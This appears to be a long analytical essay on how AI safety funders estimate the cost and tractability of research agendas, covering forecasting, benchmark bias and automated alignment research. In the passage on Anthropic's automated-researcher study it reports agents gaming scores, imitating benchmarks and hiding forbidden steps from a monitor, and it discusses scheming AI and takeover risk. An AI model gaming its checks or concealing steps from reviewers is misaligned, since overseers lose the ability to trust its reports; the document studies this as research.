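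Funders who review their own grants tend to report effects that are hard to count. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, ran a competition for AI safety grants with support from Open Philanthropy. In its follow-up, Open Philanthropy credited the competition with getting AI researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what safety work they might do, and with making the subject seem more legitimate. It also thought its advice had improved communication with applicants, some of whom were unhappy that the organisers had cut the average grant to fund more projects. These effects may well have been worth more than the papers the grants produced, but nobody knows how many of the researchers would have entered the field anyway as AI improved.

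### What four cases can show

In each of the four agendas, people could soon check something, and they disagreed about something else.

| Agenda | What researchers could check early | What decided its value for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Whether a theorem was correct | Whether it applied to trained networks |
| RLHF | Whether people preferred the answers | Whether people could judge more capable systems, and how much it sped up AI |
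| Sparse autoencoders | Whether the features were readable | Whether they did better than simpler tools |
| Superalignment | Whether weak supervision worked when the answers were known | Whether it would work when they weren't, and whether the company would keep paying |

Agendas described as tractable mostly produced the kind of results they promised. MIRI's theorists proved theorems, and interpretability researchers found readable features in large models. Such progress meets the 2014 definition of tractability, but funders need more than that. The research that taught the most about whether these results were useful, such as Google DeepMind's test against a linear probe, often took fewer resources and could have been done earlier.

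Four cases are too few to estimate how often agendas succeed. Only RLHF clearly did what its backers said it would. A random sample of four would contain exactly one success about 29 percent of the time if one agenda in ten succeeds, and about 25 percent of the time if half do, so the result barely distinguishes the two rates. The sample also isn't random, because agendas become well known by making bold promises or by leading to a commercial product, and the little-known ones that ended after a single grant are missing.

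The cases give a reason to doubt judgements made soon after a result. A reviewer in 2018 might reasonably have called RLHF a minor technique for simulated robots, and a reviewer in mid-2024 might have called sparse autoencoders the field's greatest success. A better test would use a large set of forecasts written before the work began, each with a date and a measurable result. It would include failed grants as well as successful ones. Coefficient Giving already asks its staff to forecast each grant's chance of success, so it could publish how those forecasts turned out.

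## Whether estimates of cost and success are biased upwards

An estimate for an agenda is too optimistic if it overstates the chance of success or understates the cost. Random errors in these estimates partly cancel out over many grants. But if most errors are optimistic, funders get less safety for their money than they think, and the agendas with the most optimistic backers get the most money.

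### Experts who rate their own fields

O'Brien and colleagues began by inviting the researchers listed first on the publications they had used as examples of each area. People who have spent years on a subject usually think it promising, and some of them might hope for a share of the $10 million that the survey asked about. That may partly explain why 52 of the 53 respondents were optimistic.

The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own specialities. They asked people to rate only areas they knew, partly so that any favouritism would be similar across areas. If every rater adds the same half point, the ranking hardly changes but all the areas look better than they are. That inflation would mislead a funder choosing between AI safety and malaria much more than one choosing between two safety areas. Uneven favouritism distorts the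 ranking more. An area with unbiased averages of 3.5 on both questions would have a promise score of 12.25 and come around 50th. If its raters alone added half a point to each answer, it would score 16 and come about 20th.

Some of the ratings suggest that respondents weren't simply promoting their subjects. Those who rated research on how training algorithms search for good solutions gave it the lowest score in the survey. Those who rated access control thought it highly important but gave it only 2.75 for tractability, although a higher score would have strengthened the case for a grant.

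Studies of grant review have found bias both for and against work close to the reviewer's own. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Danielle Li, 2017) found that reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health favoured applicants whose work was related to their own, but also judged the quality of that work more accurately. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau and colleagues, 2016) found that reviewers who were assigned proposals at random gave lower marks to those close to their own expertise. Experts can probably see more of the flaws in a specific proposal. The 2025 survey asked about whole areas and gave respondents no proposal to criticise, so favouritism seems the likelier error there.

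### Choosing the highest estimate

A funder can overestimate an agenda even if its assessors were unbiased. Suppose ten agendas are each worth exactly 10 units, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 14.6 on average. A funder who backs that agenda will get almost a third less than expected, because it ranked first only by having the largest upward error. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

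The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, and to move unreliable estimates further:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\,(x - m)$$

Here $x$ is the original estimate, $m$ is the average true value of agendas of this kind, $s$ is the standard deviation of those true values, and $e$ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. If $m$ is 10 and $s$ is 2, an estimate of 15 with $e = 3$ falls to about 11.5. An estimate of 14 with $e = 1$ falls only to 13.2, so the second agenda is the better choice.

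The correction matters for the 2025 survey because few people rated most of its leading areas. Forecasting new abilities ranked first, with averages of 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability from only three or four people. Detecting hidden capabilities ranked sixth, with averages of 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability from sixteen people. Suppose that the true averages centre on 3.7, close to the scores of areas in the middle of the ranking, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that individual raters differ from the true average by about one point. The corrected promise score is then 16.9 for forecasting new abilities and 17.6 for detecting hidden capabilities, which puts the sixth area ahead of the first.

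The result depends on $m$, the average for agendas of the same kind, but the formula doesn't determine which agendas those are, and people can disagree about it. The choice matters most for an unusual theoretical agenda, which has a large $e$, so the formula moves its estimate most of the way to the average. The correction may be too generous if the average comes from all safety research, and too harsh if it comes from past theoretical agendas that failed.

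### How long research takes

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports a study of students writing honours theses, who expected to finish in 34 days on average but took 55. When asked how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, they gave an average answer of 49 days, which was still too short. Only about 30 percent finished by the date they had predicted.

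These were single students with short projects, so the ratio may not hold for a research team. But the students, like a team proposing an agenda, had to predict how long it would take to work something out. If a team that plans for three years overruns by the same proportion, it will need almost five. If dangerous systems arrive in four years, the team will finish almost a year too late, even though its plan left a year to spare.

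The same error does much less harm to an estimate with no deadline. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the value of a dollar depends on the logarithm of the effort that a solution might need. If a funder thinks a solution could take up to 1,000 times the present effort and the true limit is 1,600 times, the funder overestimates that value by only about 7 percent. The planning fallacy therefore matters little for basic research on a problem of unknown difficulty, where the estimate is already very uncertain. But it could decide whether an agenda is worth funding if its backers promise results before a particular system arrives.

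*Thinking, Fast and Slow* (Kahneman, 2011) recommends checking a forecast against the results of similar projects. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum on decision-making, and its members guessed that the work would take about two years. One of them knew of comparable teams but had not used this knowledge in his own forecast. When Kahneman asked how those teams had done, the member said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. A funder can ask applicants how long similar agendas took before asking for their schedule, although AI safety has few finished agendas to compare.

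### Progress that research did not cause

Estimates of success also go wrong if researchers measure the wrong thing. An agenda may seem tractable because scores on its benchmark are rising, even though they would rise anyway as companies build more capable models. Ren and colleagues looked for this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024).

They first collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of ability, such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ. This score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

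The correlation was around 80 percent for several popular benchmarks, including ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It was much weaker for tests of social bias. For tests of dangerous knowledge about weapons, the correlation was strongly negative, because more capable models answered more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers define safety goals that they can measure separately from general capability.

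A correlation of 80 percent can arise innocently, because models that know more repeat fewer misconceptions. But in that case the safety research has little counterfactual impact, since scores would have improved without it. A funder who pays for work on such a benchmark and sees scores rise by ten points should check how much they rose for models that didn't use the work.

The 2024 study covered models that companies have since replaced, and the correlations may differ for current ones. A later benchmark by an overlapping team, *MASK* (2025), shows that researchers can measure a safety property separately from ability. It asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say something else, for example by giving it the role of a publicist. A model counts as dishonest if it contradicts its own belief, but not if it is sincerely mistaken. Larger models had more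 accurate beliefs but were no more honest. A truthfulness test that combined accuracy and honesty would have shown progress, and readers could have concluded that the honesty problem was getting easier.

### Questions that are too narrow

Researchers can also choose poorly and fail often without misjudging anything. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025) gives an economic model of this, in which questions lie along a line and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. Each researcher picks a question and decides how hard to search. Existing knowledge gives less guidance on questions farther from it, so those need more effort for the same chance of success. A discovery benefits society by answering one question and improving people's guesses about nearby ones.

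Let $d$ be the distance from the edge of existing knowledge to the new question, and let $q$ be the greatest uncertainty at which society will still act on a guess instead of doing nothing. For distances up to $4q$, a successful discovery is worth

$$V(d) = d - \frac{d^2}{6q}$$

This is largest when $d = 3q$. A nearer discovery covers few new questions, and one farther away leaves people too uncertain about the questions in between. The researcher, however, maximises

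$$\rho\,V(d) - \eta\,c(\rho)\,d$$

where $\rho$ is the chance of success, $c(\rho)$ rises with the effort needed to reach that chance, and $\eta$ is the cost of effort. Because distance adds to the cost, the researcher always chooses a question between $2q$ and $3q$ away, which is nearer than the best distance for society.

When such a search succeeds, the initial loss is small, since a discovery at $2q$ is worth 89 percent of one at $3q$. Later researchers lose more. The table compares two steps of $3q$ with a jump of $6q$ followed by a discovery halfway back, for $q = 1$.

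| | Two steps of 3 | Jump of 6, then fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first discovery | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| Value of the second discovery | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| Total value added | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Uncertainty that the second researcher faces | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The total is the same, but the second researcher works between two known answers and needs half as much effort for the same chance of success. In the model with $\eta = 1$, a researcher at the edge of knowledge chooses a question about 2.1 away and succeeds 36 percent of the time. A researcher who finds a gap of 6 chooses the middle of it and succeeds 54 percent of the time. Carnehl and Schneider therefore conclude that researchers left to themselves choose overly narrow questions and fail too often. Nobody in the model is overconfident, so a high failure rate in a field isn't by itself evidence that its researchers overestimate their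 chances.

In the model, a successful jump makes the questions beyond it more tractable, but a score based only on a project's own chance of success leaves out this benefit. A funder who uses such scores would therefore prefer the short step, which is more likely to succeed.

Gans (2026), in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, points out that this argument depends heavily on costs. If research is free, society never gains by making a long jump and then filling in the gap, because the total benefit is the same either way and the jump delivers less of it at the start. Carnehl and Schneider agree, and also find that jumps aren't worthwhile when research is very expensive, because later researchers will probably fail to fill the gap. In their example with $\eta = 1$, a jump of $6q$ is worthwhile only if society values a benefit in the next period at more than about 60 percent of the same benefit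 now. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon may value later benefits less than that, because each period brings a risk that later discoveries come too late. The comparison also assumes that the first jump succeeds, which is the hardest part.

A 2022 version of the model also considers how to fund jumps. Grants that reduce the cost of research move researchers towards $3q$ but never past it. To get longer jumps, the funder has to add a reward for difficult discoveries. Most AI safety funders give grants, so if the model is right, they will mainly get more research on fairly safe questions.

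The model describes a mature field in which everybody can tell how far one question is from another, which nobody can do for alignment. It may still be useful where knowledge already has a large gap, because it implies that filling the gap should come before work on more distant questions. AI safety arguably has such a gap between theorems about idealised agents and experiments on trained networks. The model would then support work that connects the two over another distant theorem, even though a researcher in either camp might find the connecting work less attractive.

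### When pessimists were wrong

Some people who worried about alignment have found parts of it easier than they expected. Transformer reports that in 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun debated whether people could get an AI to understand human values. At the time, the leading systems learned by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games against itself, and it wasn't clear how anyone could teach such a system ethics. Companies later built models that learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and the models picked up a good understanding of human values from it.

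Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, even though researchers had put less effort into them than he hoped. This is direct evidence that he had underestimated tractability. Dalrymple also found current models better aligned than he had anticipated. But both were recalling their earlier expectations, and the article is about why some researchers have become calmer, so it would naturally quote people who were pleasantly surprised. Greenblatt also expects many methods to fail once models are far more capable than people, so the pessimists may have been wrong only about the easier part of the problem.

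Pessimism is also harder to detect than optimism. When a funder backs an agenda that fails, the failure is on record, but nobody learns that a rejected agenda would have succeeded unless another funder supports it. A review of past grants will therefore find many estimates of success that were too high and few that were too low, even if funders make both mistakes equally often.

Excessive caution loses more when the rejected agendas looked better. Suppose a funder receives 50 proposals that cost $1 million each, and each has a 2 percent chance of a result worth $100 million. Together they would cost $50 million and return $100 million on average. A funder who assumes that all the estimates are three times too high will reject every proposal, giving up a net gain of $50 million if the estimates were fair. If they really were three times too high, funding all the proposals would have lost about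 $17 million. For proposals that only just pass the test, wrongly funding them loses more than wrongly rejecting them. If the estimated return is $1.20 for each dollar, rejecting them gives up $10 million if the estimates are fair, while funding them loses $30 million if the estimates are three times too high. So a funder has good reason to discount estimates when the decision is close, but should hesitate to reject an agenda that looks several times better than the alternatives just because its backers are probably optimistic.

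### Forecasting agendas in advance

People could settle much of this argument by writing down forecasts and scoring them later. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if something happens, so the price serves as a forecast. Wentworth complained in *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* that almost all the alignment questions on these markets were about when advanced AI would arrive, and wanted questions whose answers would help a researcher or grantmaker decide what to do next.

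The forum user tailcalled responded with *AI Research Program Prediction Markets*, which covered natural abstractions, infra-Bayesianism, shard theory (which studies how training shapes a system's values) and research on AI that works like the human brain. Tailcalled would judge after four years whether each programme had produced an important result. A commenter pointed out that all the markets depended heavily on how many important results one expects from the whole field, and tailcalled replied with a rough guess that the four programmes would produce a total of 2.2. If those results were spread evenly and independently, each programme would have about a 42 percent chance of producing at least one.

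Such markets are easy to settle when one person judges the outcome, but traders are then forecasting that person's opinion. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, one user asked whether they themselves would think in 2025 that safety researchers should focus mainly on aligning AI systems that do AI research. The market stood at 53 percent at one point, and Manifold later recorded the answer as no. One question at 53 percent is not enough to tell whether the traders were too optimistic.

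*AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) used markets to choose projects for a training programme in Cambridge. Geodesic, a safety research start-up, had nine proposals and planned to pick one from each of three groups. Traders bet on outcomes for each proposal, such as whether the team would publish a paper within nine months, whether a leading conference would accept it, and whether it would get ten citations within a year. A post on the forum LessWrong about the work also counted if it got enough votes. Geodesic would choose the proposals with the best average and cancel the bets on the others.

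These outcomes measure whether people notice the research, so an agenda that impresses the forum would do well whether or not it makes AI safer. Averaging the probabilities causes another problem, because some questions apply only if an earlier outcome occurs. Suppose one project has a 30 percent chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 70 percent chance of acceptance and an 85 percent chance of ten citations. For another project, these chances are 90, 35 and 50 percent. The first has the higher average, 62 percent against 58, but only a 21 percent chance of producing an accepted paper, compared with 32 percent for the second.

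A reader asked whether Geodesic would choose some projects at random. The price in this kind of market can reflect what a choice reveals about a project as well as the effects of choosing it. If traders think Geodesic will pick a project only when its mentors know something encouraging, they will bid up the price. Geodesic decided against random choices, partly because the mentors were also trading, so the price would already reflect their knowledge.

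FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* addresses this problem by forecasting how each project would do with and without a particular donation. The author works at FutureSearch, which sells forecasting software. In 2026 the company's AI forecaster assessed 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money at the end of July. For each, it estimated the chance that a named outside body would publicly act on the project's work by the end of 2028, for example by using its tools in an official test of a model. The table gives the estimates for five of the proposals.

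| Project | Full request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |
| Transluce | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
| Thane Ruthenis's work on world-models | $200,000 | 21% | 34% |
| Abram Demski's work on trust between agents | $144,000 | 22% | 33% |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |

Timaeus is the most likely of the five to succeed, but it ranks last by how much the donation adds. The donation hardly changes its chances, partly because other donors may step in. The outcomes differ from project to project, so the gains aren't directly comparable. FutureSearch also says that its forecaster can miss warning signs that barely affect the probability.

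*How accurate are our predictions?*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2022, gives the best record so far. It covers more than 700 scored forecasts that staff made about their grants, such as the chance that a grantee would reach a milestone within a year. Overall, events happened about as often as the staff had forecast, so the forecasts showed no large bias towards success. But the average Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, was about 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50 percent. The staff could therefore only slightly distinguish the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The forecasts covered all the foundation's causes, not just AI safety, and a grantee can meet a milestone without improving safety.

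FutureSearch's forecasts will be harder to learn from because there are so few. If donors meet every request in full, its estimates imply between eight and nine successes out of 18 projects. Even if the estimates are unbiased and the projects independent, the actual number will often be two higher or lower. Five successes would therefore be only weak evidence that the estimates were too optimistic, and strong evidence would require about four or fewer.

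## Whether automated research makes agendas cheaper

The estimates so far mostly assume that people do the research, at about past speeds and prices, but AI systems now do part of it. If these systems make experiments cheaper, they lower the cost that the expected-value formula subtracts and shorten the tasks in Steinhardt's ordering rule. They would also change what another $10 million would buy, which experts last rated for O'Brien and colleagues in early 2025. Cheaper research may be a reason to wait, since the same grant could pay for far more work in a year. It may also favour some agendas over others, because AI systems that produce results quickly help most where someone can check those results quickly.

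The saving depends on how an agenda divides its cost between producing results and judging them. Suppose people spend a share $v$ of the budget on judging results, and AI makes everything else $k$ times cheaper. The agenda's cost, as a fraction of what it was, is then

$$v + \frac{1-v}{k}$$

If $k$ is 40, the cost of an agenda that spends 20 percent of its budget on judging falls to 22 percent of what it was. The cost of an agenda that spends 80 percent on judging falls only to 80.5 percent, and making the AI faster could not bring it below 80 percent.

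Automation can reverse the ranking of two agendas by lowering their costs unequally. Suppose an agenda with quick tests would bring 8 units of value and a conceptual one would bring 9, and each costs 4 units. The conceptual agenda then has the higher net value, 5 against 4. If automation cuts the cost of the testable agenda to 0.9 and that of the conceptual one to 3.2, their net values become 7.1 and 5.8. The ranking changes even though nobody has learned anything new about the value of either agenda's results.

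### Ten failures that researchers can score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on costs in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. They chose ten faults that existing benchmarks measure.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
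| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request that somebody has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
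| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model, and wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any result. A separate copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour, received a score, and tried again.

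For each of three to five benchmarks, the scoring measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes. The method's score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40 percent, although the ordinary average is 57. If a method brings no improvement on one benchmark, it scores zero overall. This makes it hard for an agent to succeed by exploiting a single test. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others.

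According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap across the ten failures. The top-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly held up when tested with Petri, an auditing tool that uses simulated conversations to try to draw out misbehaviour.

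#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

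Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could test and revise their ideas and the people could not. Under the scoring rule, that restriction hurt the human scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both kept the model's general abilities intact and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that one benchmark score had not changed might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

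The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it is subject to the optimiser's curse. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method closed 85 percent of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20 percent on average. It also reports that the agents' best method scored only 20 percent above the best human proposal, so the best person closed between 60 and 70 percent in a single attempt.

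The difference in price is easier to trust. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, while they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours therefore cost about $960, excluding the computers that train the models, and produce some 150 tested ideas. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200 and produce one untested idea.

These savings apply to work that begins after people have chosen the failures, built and validated the benchmarks, and set the rules, and most of the result depended on those earlier steps. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Agents that explored a wider range of ideas did no better. Giving an agent a human idea to start from didn't help either, which suggests that on such problems a shortage of experienced researchers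 matters less than it did. Because the agents are cheap to run, new benchmarks are more valuable, since each can now be used to guide hundreds of experiments.

Anthropic also tried the method on a more realistic target. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is a striking result for anyone who hopes each model can help align a stronger successor. However, the experiment targeted and measured the same ten failures, whereas a company's training has to deal with many others, some so rare or new that nobody has a benchmark for them. Anthropic also didn't check whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where Hubinger expects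 problems.

Chen and colleagues found attempts by the agents to cheat in 39 of 1,601 transcripts and excluded them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. The monitor was the same model as the agents and relied on them revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which Anthropic warns future models may not do.

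An earlier experiment by Anthropic had the same basic design. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve the performance gap recovered, a measure that OpenAI's Superalignment team introduced for weak models supervising strong ones, and a server scored each idea. The company's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that the agents outperformed human researchers and calls automating this kind of research "already practical", but that claim is limited to similar research. Chen and colleagues also qualified the title of their later study, first published as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by dropping "reliably" and adding "well-characterized".

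### Work that nobody can score

An agent could do all the engineering for a study well and still reach an answer that experts would reject. Anthropic's agents received a numerical score after every attempt, whereas open-ended research requires judging which experiment is worth running and whether its result means anything.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* around this difference. He distinguishes three kinds of work by how people can evaluate it:

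- In "number-go-up" research, a metric shows whether an idea worked.
- In normal science, researchers interpret experiments and argue about them, but the world keeps supplying evidence.
- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, so people have to judge the argument itself, as they do in philosophy or in forecasting the distant future.

Carlsmith classifies research by how it can be tested, not by how much thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could check it with mathematics and observation.

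Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating alignment research outside the conceptual category. People have a decent record of evaluating biology, physics and computer science, and companies that want AI to do those sciences will pay to solve the remaining problems of evaluation. Much alignment research resembles those fields, so by the time AI can automate them, it should be able to automate that part of alignment too. Conceptual alignment research lacks both the record and the commercial pressure. Carlsmith hopes that a large amount of automated empirical work, for example on how to supervise models, would make it safer to hand over the conceptual work later. His argument assumes that the AI isn't scheming, meaning secretly working against the people who use it. A scheming AI could withhold good ideas as well as supply bad ones.

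One critic replied that ordinary science already depends on conceptual work that tests alone don't supply. When the critic looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. Repeating the measurements would only confirm both figures. The critic thinks the shorter one measures how fast the chemical drifts away, which somebody mistook for reabsorption. Carlsmith answered that once someone suggests this explanation, an experiment could probably test it, so the case belongs to normal science.

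The critic's stronger point is that the flaws an AI reviewer misses are hard to detect. If the reviewer flags an oversight in a study, a person can usually check it, but nobody can easily check a judgment that the study is fine. Suppose half of all studies contain a serious conceptual flaw, and the reviewer catches 70 percent of the flawed studies and never flags a sound one. A study that it passes still has a 23 percent chance of being flawed, and in practice no one knows what share of flaws the reviewer catches. Carlsmith replies that this problem affects every field that wants good suggestions from AI, so it doesn't show that alignment is harder to automate than other fields.

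*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes what could follow from such errors. An automated programme might fail because the AI sabotages it, or because it finds no solution and everyone knows it. It might also produce a convincing but wrong case that the next system is safe. This could happen even if no AI intends harm, because many alignment tasks are too vague for people or other agents to supervise well. Developers would then release the system with false confidence. In the longer version of Nyrup's formula, this is the damage from accepting a false hypothesis, and automated research can increase it by producing more hypotheses to accept.

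The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Curve Bends You* (2026), applies the worry to what he takes to be the AI companies' strategy of fixing the faults of present models and having those models work out the rest. He thinks alignment is among the hardest things for an AI to get right, even if it means well, and that each generation would amplify the last one's mistakes, though he concedes that nobody has a better plan. Anthropic's results don't resolve his objection, since they come from faults that people had already defined.

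Some theoretical work falls on the right side of Carlsmith's line, because a computer can check a formal proof. An AI that proves theorems could therefore make part of agent foundations very easy. The hard part would be choosing definitions that describe real systems, which was already the main point of disagreement in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI.

### Illusions of pursuitworthiness

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, to explain why low cost is a good reason to pursue an idea. Finding one shape by experiment can take weeks or months, while a prediction takes seconds, and the public database now holds more than 214 million predictions. If scientists have a hundred ideas and a new tool makes all but the most valuable one far cheaper to pursue, they may reasonably set that one aside and pursue the other ninety-nine,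 because they will learn more in total for the same money.

The same tools can mislead people about what is worth pursuing. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues describe three such illusions.

- **Spurious plausibility.** An AI makes an idea look better supported than it is. AlphaFold sometimes predicts a stable shape for part of a protein that has none, and researchers may then design experiments around it.
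- **Illusory fertility.** An AI's ideas look more fruitful than they turn out to be. In a 2025 study of language-processing research, experts rated ideas from language models below those from other experts, even after experienced researchers had carried them out.
- **Efficiency traps.** Researchers pursue poor ideas because trying them is easy, or choose what is quick now and pay for it later. Some structural biologists fear that good predictions will draw effort away from understanding how proteins fold, and that the field will be poorer for it.

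The efficiency trap is the most likely of these to distort safety funding. Suppose a team can run ten experiments and chooses its ideas carefully, so that two of the ten are good. A test that detects 80 percent of good ideas and wrongly passes 5 percent of bad ones will give about two positive results, of which 80 percent are real. Now suppose agents make it possible to try 150 ideas, of which three are good. The test will pass about ten, and only a quarter of those will be real. The team finds 2.4 good ideas on average instead of 1.6, but it has to check five times as many candidates, and a funder who counts positive results will think the agenda has become five times as productive. Anthropic's held-out benchmark partly protects against this because it retests the winners on questions that weren't used to choose them.

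Curtis-Trudel and colleagues also point out that researchers often chase the top score on a benchmark without being sure that it measures the ability in question. Automation makes this more tempting, since an agent can raise a score overnight. A funder could respond by asking what a proposed study would be worth if it cost as much as it would have in 2024. If it would be worth very little, its low cost is probably the main reason for doing it.

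### Waiting and running out of time

The prospect that AI will soon do some research almost free of charge is a weaker reason to put off paying people for it than it seems, because nobody knows which work AI will take over. If returns are logarithmic, funders should divide money among agendas in proportion to the value of doubling each one's funding. Suppose two agendas are equally valuable, but there is a 90 percent chance that AI will later do all the work on one of them anyway. Doubling that agenda's funding is then worth a tenth as much in expectation, so it should get about 9 percent of the money. If it is also three times as important as the other, its share rises to 23 percent.

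Waiting also uses up time. Suppose a quick agenda takes one year and would be worth 10 units, a long one takes five years and would be worth 30, and either is worth nothing if dangerous systems arrive before it is finished. The table shows the expected value of each agenda for different yearly chances of such systems arriving, and the expected value of the long agenda if AI help shortens it to three years.

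| Yearly chance that dangerous systems arrive | Quick agenda | Long agenda, five years | Long agenda, three years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 17.7 | 21.9 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 9.8 | 15.4 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.8 |

Without help from AI, the long agenda loses its lead at a yearly risk between 20 and 30 percent. With help, it is still ahead at 30 percent but not at 50. The columns aren't independent, since AI that can finish a research programme two years early can probably also speed up the building of dangerous systems. A team that relies on AI to complete its agenda should therefore assume a higher yearly risk than one that doesn't. It should also start with the parts that AI will find hardest, such as settling the definitions and building the tests.

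### How advisers changed their priorities

Careers advisers began to act on this reasoning before the strongest evidence was available. 80,000 Hours wrote in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that laws and norms for artificial general intelligence were still unsettled, and that it wanted to help more people influence them before they were settled.

By late 2026 the advice had become more urgent. On 22 October, 80,000 Hours (2026) published eight strategic updates by its podcast host Rob Wiblin for people who work at AI companies. He asked them whether events had overtaken their projects, and told them to move immediately if their project was not their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) or to stop it going badly wrong. This test concerns the best use of the next few months, so a sound project that would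 produce useful results only in 2030 could fail it.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said in November that he expected much faster progress within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. He expects AI to do for AI research what it has already done for mathematics. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he thinks they should probably slow down now. These short timelines haven't led him to give up theory. He still leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on a theoretical approach meant as a backup if today's methods fail completely.

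*It's still up to us in 2027* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports the priorities of Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on what would help if little time remains. Zabel recommends that most people influence AI companies, work on policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that can produce results quickly. She adds that if only a year is left and a career change takes three months, someone who waits another month loses more than 10 percent of the good they could still do. Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours and some of the groups she names.

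The 10 percent figure assumes that the year is the last. Someone who gives that a 40 percent chance, and otherwise expects five years, has about 38 useful months ahead on average, and a month's delay loses less than 3 percent of them. The loss is larger if work in the short scenario matters more, as Zabel's priorities imply. But the difference between the two percentages is large enough to change the decision for a person halfway through a long project, who would have to give up assured progress to start something uncertain elsewhere.

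In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, and also if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. Applied to funding, his argument supports paying for quick work and some slow work at the same time, rather than moving everyone to projects that can finish by next summer.

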